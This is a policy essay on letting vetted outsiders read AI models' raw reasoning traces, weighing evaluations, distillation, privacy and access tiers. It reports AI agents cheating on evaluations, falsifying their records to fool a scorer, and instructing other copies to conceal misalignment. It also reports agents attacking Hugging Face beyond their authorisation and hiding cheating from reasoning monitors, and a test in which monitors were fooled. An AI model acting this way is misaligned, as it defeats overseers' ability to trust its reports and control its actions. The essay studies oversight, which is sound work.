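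The evidence on motive came from the incidents in the report, which Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts as 44. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these came from public documents such as system cards, private disclosures by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

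METR also judged that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. It relied on information about the models' architecture, which ruled out long chains of serial reasoning without written text, and on four benchmarks that it ran with the reasoning switched off. Reading traces could not have established this need, because a model that wrote out its reasoning might have managed without doing so. METR also had the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The judgement applied to the models of early 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, could do considerably more without writing anything.

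In one experiment in the assessment, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic took the place of a model and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The notes are analogous to a model's chain of thought, so the result supports monitoring reasoning as well as actions. The analogy is limited, though, because nobody had trained the researcher in ways that might affect what went into the notes.

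The published findings can't be sorted by company. METR tried not to invite comparisons, and participants could have their information anonymised or leave the exercise without any announcement.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, again with the raw chain of thought. The main result should have been a time horizon, METR's usual measure of how capable an agent is. Each task has a length, which is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of this form:

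p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. GPT-5's horizon had been about 2 hours 15 minutes.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with runs like these:

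| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and its horizon looks shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds in 7 of 10, and the horizon looks longer. If the four cheating runs are excluded, it succeeds in 3 of 6, or half, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours.

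None of the three methods is neutral. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did. Discarding the runs pushes the estimate up if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, because the discarded runs are then the ones it would have failed. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Its top, 11,400 hours, is nearly 900 times its bottom and equals more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it does not consider its tasks reliable anywhere near 270 hours.

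METR doesn't explain in its account how it detected the cheating, so it is unclear how much the raw reasoning contributed. Both of its examples involve things the model did, so a careful reader of the actions could have found them. Someone who received only the final scores would have recorded two successes. Reasoning would be most useful in ambiguous cases, such as when a model comes across the answer while looking for something else and has to decide whether to use it.

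METR also reported that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, which the raw reasoning is the natural place to observe. METR learned of some of the more worrying behaviour from OpenAI instead. OpenAI described incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

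METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI could detect this much cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that a future model with a cleaner record might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection, and that no ordinary pre-release test could settle the matter. The reassurance looks weaker in hindsight because OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

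### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a program through one specified weakness and retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

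METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the largest outside reading of raw traces described here. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted. They also interviewed OpenAI's researchers.

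From the outside, the attack looks like an attempt to steal the answers. The reasoning gives a different picture. METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave:

| Reason found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
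| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI model picked one main reason per agent, it labeled about 60% of agents as trying to understand the scoring program and about 30% as looking for solutions or transcripts. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

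The agents' interest in scoring came from a mistaken belief. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. These agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag without breaking in, but they thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Without knowing about this belief, it is hard to understand why agents that already had the right answer attacked another company anyway. Much of this is also clear from the messages, because the agents discussed the scoring constantly.

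In the private reasoning from a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Without this evidence, a defender of the models could argue that the agents, whose assigned job was hacking, mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. A few agents held back for ethical reasons, and one decided not to take part at all, but such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, which a log of actions would not show. It found between three and six, none of which did so.

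METR found falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which the record showed one command or result when something else had happened. All the cases it found were small tests in which agents practised fooling the scoring program, and their preparations were visible in their actions. In one transcript, the recorded output of a command is false, and the agent notes excitedly in its next piece of reasoning that the trick worked. METR looked for agents planning to doctor their chain of thought in the same way and found none. It suspected this was because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, so the agents had learned not to worry about a scorer reading it. In these transcripts, the reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the actions, though people usually treat actions as firmer evidence.

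The investigators could read only a small part of this material themselves. They delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of one draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case described a malicious code change without making clear that the agent had disguised it. Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. That makes the counts of rare behaviour, such as the handful of agents that considered raising the alarm, less certain than the broad account of what happened.

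METR's findings also changed as OpenAI shared more transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR did not learn until then that agents had successfully falsified their records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

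METR could test whether the larger set was complete because it had the message board as a separate record. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent or an automated script. An evaluator who receives only traces cannot make this check.

### Gaps in the record

These cases are few, and the companies decided who could take part. OpenAI supplied the traces in every case except the four-company assessment, so there is little public evidence on what outsiders would find in the reasoning of Claude or Gemini. Companies may also be more willing to agree to such work when they expect favorable findings, although OpenAI is unlikely to have expected them after the attack on Hugging Face.

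METR ran the same evaluation with and without raw traces in its monitorability experiment on GPT-5, and OpenAI has made similar comparisons on its own models. The researchers in these tests knew what the model had done. In the real assessments, investigators used all their evidence together, and nobody has gone back to check which conclusions would hold without the reasoning.

The Hugging Face transcripts would suit such a test. A team given only the actions and messages would probably identify the agents' interest in scoring, because the agents wrote to one another about it. The team would have much less evidence of the doubts that agents kept to themselves. A team also given summaries would do better only if the summariser had kept a single sentence of doubt from a transcript of several million tokens.

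## The risks of letting outsiders read raw reasoning

OpenAI cited competition as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning from users. Raw traces could help rivals train their models. Companies and researchers have since objected that traces could contain dangerous instructions, repeat people's private information or reveal how a company trains its models. A company that expects outsiders to read its traces might also start training its models to write more presentable ones.

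Most of these objections are about showing traces to the public. Giving access to a few vetted readers is much safer in some respects, but it can be worse for personal data.

### How traces train another model

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

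Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed how few traces the technique can need. They distilled a Google model whose interface returned its reasoning at the time, in four steps:

1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from maths and science competitions and exams.
2. They sent the questions to the Google model (the "teacher") and recorded its trace and answer for each.
3. They narrowed the collection to 1,000 examples. They dropped badly formatted ones and questions that two weaker models could already solve, then chose from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces.
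4. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (the "student"), to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

The last step adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the question, the y's are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer, and p is the probability the student gives each token after seeing everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the total. Raising the chance to 80% cuts this to 0.22. Training on many examples in this way makes the student more likely to reason as the teacher does. An answer such as "809" contains only a few tokens and doesn't show how to reach it, while a trace can contain thousands of tokens that do.

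The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The student solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers also made it think for longer. Selecting the traces mattered, since a student trained on 1,000 random traces solved only 11. One trained on all 59,000 solved 16, which is no real improvement over 15 on a 30-problem exam.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student model's original training already included a lot of reasoning, and that the 1,000 traces only activated the ability. If so, 1,000 traces would help a rival much less if it already had a good reasoning model, as the companies now accused of distillation do.

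Later work suggests that larger collections are more useful. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that students kept improving as the number of traces grew, even when the researchers picked the traces at random. Hard questions that needed long and varied reasoning helped most. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes open collections of 17,000 to 1.2 million traces. A student that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same AIME, compared with 50% for the student trained on 1,000. So a thousand traces can greatly improve a model that reasons poorly, but matching a strong teacher probably takes many more.

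### How much secrecy prevents

Companies hide reasoning traces partly to prevent distillation, but a rival can also learn from what they do show. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher because its real traces are public, and compared how well a small Qwen model learned from those traces and from artificial ones they had reconstructed from R1's answers and summaries.

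| What the student trained on | Maths test (MATH500) | Science and maths test (JEEBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| Answers and real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

The maths test isn't very informative, because the student was already good at it. On the other test, training on real traces gave a score 22 points higher than training on answers alone, and reconstructed traces achieved about two thirds of that gain. Hiding the traces therefore gave some protection, but less than a company might hope. Training on answers and summaries without reconstruction made the student worse than no extra training did.

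The researchers also tried this on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that hides its reasoning. Their best reconstructed traces raised the student's JEEBench score to 43.7%. R1's freely available traces had given the same score, so in this case the reconstructed traces offered no advantage over those from an open model.

Wang (2026) goes further, reporting in *TraceForge* that artificial traces worked better than real ones. A student model trained on 5,000 coding examples with traces attributed to Claude Fable 5 scored 64.6% on one coding test. With artificial traces in a style closer to the student's own, it scored 68.3%. This is weak evidence, because Wang ran each setting only once and the paper promotes a data service. During training, the score of the student with Fable's traces also fell from 66% to 34% and then recovered to 65%, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. And because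 Anthropic's interface returns only summaries, the "real" traces may not have been raw.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the companies had used resellers to get around this.

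The numbers grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, included more distillation cases. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports 23 million exchanges for Moonshot over the same months and 12 million for DeepSeek in two weeks.

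Most of these exchanges probably didn't include raw traces, but the companies wanted them. In February, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract Claude's reasoning. By September, according to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had succeeded. It also linked 770,609 exchanges in ten days to an effort by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8.

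Only Anthropic has the records behind these counts, so outsiders can't check them. The American government supports the general accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies, list the extraction of reasoning among their tactics, and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic's September report later accused too. He called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and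 pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation.

According to the February account, Anthropic had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Rivals already pose as researchers, and would have more reason to do so if researchers could read raw traces.

### An evaluation next to a distillation campaign

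Suppose an outside evaluator gives a model 200 tasks and runs each one ten times, producing 2,000 traces. The figures are assumed, but their size is realistic. METR's monitor went through 789 runs of GPT-5, and Apollo Research collected about 4,600 samples from the same model.

| Distillation effort | Size | The evaluator's 2,000 traces as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 traces | 200% |
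| Bespoke-Stratos (open collection) | 17,000 traces | 12% |
| OpenThoughts (open collection) | 114,000 traces | 1.8% |
| OpenThoughts3 (open collection) | 1.2 million traces | 0.17% |
| Three companies, reported February 2026 | 16 million exchanges | 0.013% |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million exchanges | 0.0013% |

The evaluator has a tiny fraction of the traces that a large campaign collects. Its traces also cover only 200 questions, so a rival would learn less from them than from 2,000 traces that each covered a different question.

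Even this small number of traces is twice what Muennighoff and colleagues needed, and evaluators tend to set hard tasks, which produce the kind of trace that *NaturalThoughts* found most useful for training. A small number of traces can also contain a lot of text. METR read about 1,300 transcripts in its Hugging Face investigation, many of them millions of tokens long. If we assume they averaged one million tokens, the total was 1.3 billion. For comparison, the American agencies said the six companies they named had obtained "billions of tokens". Much of an agent's transcript is program output rather than reasoning, but a leak of that size would still be substantial. An evaluator may also receive traces from a model before its release, when rivals have no other way to obtain them.

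The form of access matters at least as much as the volume. A thief who copies an evaluator's files gets only the traces in them, but one who steals the evaluator's login can ask the model their own questions until the company notices. Showing the reasoning publicly would permanently give every rival that second kind of access, so the risk of distillation is a good argument against public display. For vetted readers, the same risk is mainly a reason to strictly limit how much they can request. A rival that can already collect millions of exchanges would gain little from a single leaked evaluation.

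Defences against distillation can also hinder outside evaluators. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts that concentrate on a few abilities, and an evaluation can produce the same pattern. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter the responses they give suspected distillers. An evaluator using an ordinary account might therefore receive altered answers and report them as the model's real behaviour. Approved access would avoid this, because the company would know who was asking.

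### Dangerous details behind a refusal

A model can work through a dangerous request in its reasoning and then refuse it. For example, a model asked how to make a poison might recall the main ingredients before it decides not to help. Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in a model's reasoning even when its visible answer safely refused the request.

Raw traces can contain dangerous facts partly because a developer that avoids training the chain of thought, to keep it candid and useful, can't also train it to leave those facts out. If the public could read the traces, a refusal would often fail to keep those facts from the person asking, who could find them in the reasoning.

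A vetted reader is much less likely to misuse what they find, and a specialist in the subject may already know it. But evaluators who test for dangerous abilities deliberately give models hundreds of such requests, so their files could bring together dangerous material that would otherwise be scattered across millions of conversations. This risk is fairly easy to contain, because most research on traces doesn't need such material. For example, someone studying whether a model cheats at coding has no reason to read its reasoning about pathogens.

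The company could remove the dangerous passages before sharing a trace. The reader would then have to trust that it had removed nothing else, and the missing passages might explain why the model refused.

### Other people's secrets

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces through companies' public interfaces, and that these traces included personal data. They examined 315,320 pieces of reasoning from logs that developers had shared online and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. The items from real users' sessions included 62 API keys (which let a program use a private or paid service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

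That is about one sensitive item per 570 pieces of reasoning, so at the same rate an audit of ten million pieces would expose about 17,000. The true figure could be quite different, because developers' logs probably contain more passwords and API keys than ordinary conversations do, and perhaps less about people's health or relationships.

Some users had tried to remove personal information from their logs before sharing them, but could not find it in reasoning that was hidden from them. In some cases, the information came from the model's memory, not the user's message. Secrecy made these leaks worse, because a user who could see the raw trace might have noticed the password in it.

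Letting vetted outsiders read traces can put personal data at greater risk than showing customers their own traces. If a company showed each customer the traces from that customer's conversations, most of the private information would go back to the person who supplied it, whereas an auditor reading those traces would see strangers' information. The risk depends on which traces the auditor reads. An evaluator who writes all the prompts will see hardly any personal data. Traces from the company's internal use may contain employees' messages and credentials, and those from customers' conversations could contain almost anything.

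Asking customers for permission wouldn't fully solve this. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' conversations to Claude, and Internazionale adds that these sometimes included sensitive information. Infobae reports that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days. These customers thought they were using a different company's model, so they could not have agreed to let Anthropic's auditors read what they wrote.

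### Company secrets

Panfilov and colleagues also warn that traces can reveal a developer's reasoning methods and training techniques. A trace might include a rule from training, a prediction of how a grader will score the model's work, or one of the company's internal categories. Zhang and colleagues add that traces may repeat confidential instructions that a business has given the model.

Capping the number of traces outsiders can read does little to protect trade secrets. A rival needs many traces to distil a model, but a trade secret may fit in one sentence, which a reader can remember without copying and take to a new job. Although a confidentiality agreement can't make anyone forget what they have read, it protects company secrets better than a cap does.

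The evaluator's own prompts are the safest source in this respect too. The model's reasoning about a test problem could still reveal something confidential, but it is unlikely to describe next year's product. Agents inside the company may be working on that product, and training traces show which tasks the company uses and how it scores them. The company therefore often has the strongest commercial reasons to withhold the traces that would be most useful for checking its safety claims.

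Auditors may ask for information even more sensitive than traces. Davies and Guest also recommended giving qualified outsiders details of a model's architecture. In an updated version of their paper, Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's warning that such information carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". They give the example of GPT-6 Astra. Journalists have reported that it uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. A definite answer would be valuable both to rivals and to anyone trying to work out how far to trust Astra's traces.

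### Training the traces to look good

The remaining objection is that letting outsiders read the traces could make them less reliable. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

In an invented example, a model has to make a program pass a set of tests. It succeeds 30% of the time if it tries honestly and every time if it cheats. The developer gives it one point for passing and takes one away if a monitor reading the trace finds a plan to cheat.

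| What the model does | Points for passing | Penalty | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training moves the model towards whatever scores highest. If cheating is penalised when it shows in the reasoning, open cheating scores lowest, but silent cheating still scores higher than honest work, so the traces look better and the behaviour doesn't improve. The penalty may work if the model needs to write its plan down to carry it out, at least until it learns to cheat without a written plan.

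Korbak and colleagues had this danger in mind when they declined to recommend showing traces to users. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, takes the same position. The Forum's members also have commercial reasons to keep traces private, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. However, it concerns showing traces to the public, and there is little evidence on whether confidential readers have the same effect.

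Auditors and researchers would probably create less pressure than millions of users, partly because a confidential reader can ask the company about a strange passage before telling anyone else.

But a few readers can have a lot of power. If an auditor's verdict can delay a release, one bad report may hurt the company more than a thousand embarrassing screenshots from users. Suppose the auditor counts how many traces mention cheating. The company can lower the count by getting the model to stop cheating or to stop mentioning it, and the second is often easier. So the pressure depends on how many people read the traces, what the auditor measures, and what happens if the company fails.

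An auditor could reduce this pressure by also testing whether the traces are still informative, such as by checking how often they reveal cheating that the auditor can confirm independently. A company that had trained its model to hide its plans would do badly on such a test. Davies and Bearman argue similarly that publishing measures of monitorability would give developers a reason to protect it, but they concede that the incentive may be too weak. OpenAI released Astra even though the model was harder to monitor, and it drew heavy criticism, including from a US senator, after it disclosed how much harder.

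Keeping outsiders away wouldn't remove the temptation to train a model so that its traces look harmless. Companies already read their models' traces and try to correct the problems they find. An employee who wants a monitor to raise fewer alarms could do this as easily as a company that wants to please an auditor.

### Secrecy after the August 2026 finding

Outsiders have recovered hidden traces, which weakens the case for hiding them, particularly as a defence against distillation. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, at least one major rival had already obtained the text that Anthropic was hiding from its customers. Auditors and academics who kept to the terms of service still couldn't read it.

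There is still a reasonable case for not showing raw traces to everyone. Companies have since made traces harder to recover, and a rival that has to break through their defences pays more and risks losing its accounts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, real traces were still clearly better than reconstructed ones on the harder test. Hiding traces also keeps dangerous details from ordinary users, most of whom would never try to recover them.

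It weakens one objection to controlled access, because companies can no longer argue that a vetted reader would be the first source of leaks. The added risk of distillation from a careful evaluator therefore looks smaller than it did. But some of the world's best-funded AI companies had wrongly thought their hidden traces were safe, and a small non-profit evaluator could make a worse mistake. Every copy of the traces that leaves the company is another target for thieves, which favours letting people read traces where they are already stored over sending them out.

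The finding also strengthens the case for letting outsiders read raw reasoning. Users' passwords had ended up in reasoning that the users could not see, and the public learned of this only because outsiders found a way around the companies' protections. Vetted readers could have looked for the same problem with the companies' permission.

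## Access tiers: who would see what

Any plan to let vetted outsiders read raw traces must specify who qualifies, who decides and which traces the outsiders get. Most proposals use tiers, with deeper access given to fewer people on stricter terms. Their vocabulary comes from research published between 2022 and early 2024, before OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and it doesn't fit traces perfectly.

### Structured access

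In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses the title phrase to mean a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. Typically, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sets rules for who may use it, for what and how often. The rules should prevent harmful use and stop people from getting round the restrictions by modifying or copying the model. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. His main example is GPT-3, which approved users could reach through OpenAI's interface.

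Structured access depends on the difference between lending a tool and sharing information. A company can switch off a tool it has lent, but it can't take back information, which the recipient can pass on. A raw trace is information, so an evaluator who receives one still has it after the company closes their account. Rivals also want traces for distillation, one of the kinds of copying Shevlane hoped to prevent. Structured access can limit how many traces an outsider requests and on what subjects, but protecting a trace after delivery requires a contract or a place where people can read it without copying it.

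In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what researchers need from closed models. They reviewed published papers, interviewed AI researchers and recommended that companies build "research APIs". Under their principle of minimum sufficient access, each project gets only what it needs, and the most sensitive kinds of access go to the most trusted researchers. For reasoning traces, this might mean that someone studying odd vocabulary gets a random sample of short passages, while someone looking for sandbagging gets the full trace of every run. They suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could decide on each application, but conceded that somebody would still have to define the tiers, say what counts as research and make the decisions fairly.

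### Where traces fit

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs and studies the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each token.
- **White-box:** the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights, and can train it further.
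- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model may miss failures that only unusual prompts trigger, because they can't try every possible prompt and have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

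Reading a raw trace counts as black-box access, because the trace is text that the model returns after a prompt. Traces partly make up for the weakness of that access, since an auditor may find that the model reached a good answer for a bad reason. But the auditor still has to guess the right prompts, and training can shape traces as well as answers.

This scheme also sorts the five sources of traces by type of access. An evaluator who reads traces from prompts it wrote itself has black-box access. Traces from the developer's tests, internal use, training runs and customers' conversations are company records, so reading them is outside-the-box access. A company could therefore show an evaluator the raw trace for every prompt the evaluator sends and still offer only black-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider insufficient.

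Later proposals differ on how sensitive raw traces are. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three access levels, from AL1 (black-box access and little information about the model) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They put raw traces in AL1, which they consider the minimum for frontier models under the EU's code of practice. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels but put raw traces in AL2. They wrote their paper for a task force at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google.

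Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. Under Hurel and colleagues' version of AL1, a company that followed this advice could release the update without any outsider reading a raw trace. But even a minor update can change what a model writes in its reasoning, because more training can do that without making the model much more capable. A company that promises "AL1 access" should therefore say whether this includes raw traces.

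### What the main proposals ask for

Davies and Bearman make the most direct recommendation in their updated paper of November 2026, which is that developers should give qualified third parties raw, unsummarised traces through a programming interface. Their examples of third parties are embedded evaluators (who work inside the developer's premises or systems), independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. The developer would publish clear terms and share relevant details of the model's architecture that the third parties could check.

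The recommendation came from a scoring exercise in the original paper, which gave each of 21 possible developer disclosures about monitorability a score out of 25 for qualities such as how informative it is and whether outsiders can verify it. Access to traces scored highest, with 22. The scores are the authors' own judgements, but the main argument for access, that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's figures without traces, doesn't depend on them.

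The recommendation doesn't specify who accredits researchers, which governments qualify or how long access lasts. An interface returns traces only for the prompts an outsider sends, so it covers one of the five sources. An embedded evaluator might see the other four if the terms allow it.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Davies and Bearman, says the company may grant access to "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities" when this is proportionate to a specific assurance purpose. Bounding latent capabilities means estimating the most a model could do, including things it doesn't show in its answers. An evaluator who can't tell whether Gemini failed a dangerous task or held back would have a good case for access under this wording. A researcher who wanted to browse for unexpected behaviour would have a weaker one, and Google DeepMind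 would decide both requests.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade the whole audit instead of the access alone. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- **AAL-1** lasts a few weeks. The auditor tests the model through an interface, reads its traces and takes the company's statements largely at face value.
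- **AAL-2** lasts months. The auditor also reruns some of the company's own evaluations, sees samples of its logs and interviews staff.
- **AAL-3** lasts years, and the auditor can examine any part of the company.
- **AAL-4** is continuous and assumes that the company may be trying to deceive the auditors. It involves several independent teams and surprise inspections, and should be reliable enough to verify a treaty.

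In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they were very uncertain about these figures.

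Auditors can read raw traces even at AAL-1, so the higher levels mainly change which traces they get and how much control the company has over the selection. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that its samples are representative, but the first transcripts OpenAI gave METR after the Hugging Face attack left out most of the relevant activity. An AAL-3 auditor could have demanded a fuller set at the start.

The table compares the proposals. None of them uses the division into five sources, so the column on traces is an interpretation of what each would cover.

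| Proposal | Who qualifies | Who decides | Which traces | How long | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Researchers, with deeper access for the most trusted | A board independent of the company's own research | Not specified | Not specified | Minimum access for the project, confidentiality, good security |
| Charnock and colleagues, AL1 | Outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities | The company | Evaluator's own prompts | At least 20 business days | Confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, records of use |
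| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 | One evaluation organisation or a small team | At present, the company | Evaluator's own prompts | A few weeks | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-2 | Accredited evaluation organisations | At present, the company | Also the developer's tests (by rerunning some) and samples of logs | Months | Income from several clients, a waiting period for staff who change sides |
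| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-3 | Several accredited auditors | The auditors choose what to examine | Potentially all five sources | Several years | No dependence on one client, an oversight body that can inspect the audit |
| Davies and Bearman | Embedded evaluators, verification organisations, governments, accredited researchers | Not specified | Evaluator's own prompts | Not specified | Clear terms of access |
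| Google DeepMind | Case by case | The company | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Proportionate to a specific assurance purpose |

### Why architecture comes with the traces

A model can write a readable trace while doing much of its reasoning outside it. Davies and Bearman revised their framework to allow for this after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more than its predecessors without writing anything.

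An invented example shows how a design could have this effect. An ordinary Transformer runs the computation for each token once through a stack of layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of reasoning, and a problem takes 1,000 steps in sequence. The model needs at least ten passes through the stack. It writes a token at the end of each pass and has to use those tokens to carry its working forward. A "looped" model goes through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With eight loops, it can do 800 steps per token, so two tokens are enough.

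Both models might still write 500-token traces. A reader couldn't tell from the text that the ordinary model had depended on its trace and the looped model had hardly needed one. An outsider with details of the architecture could calculate how much reasoning each model can do between tokens. METR used this kind of information in its four-company assessment to rule out long chains of unwritten reasoning.

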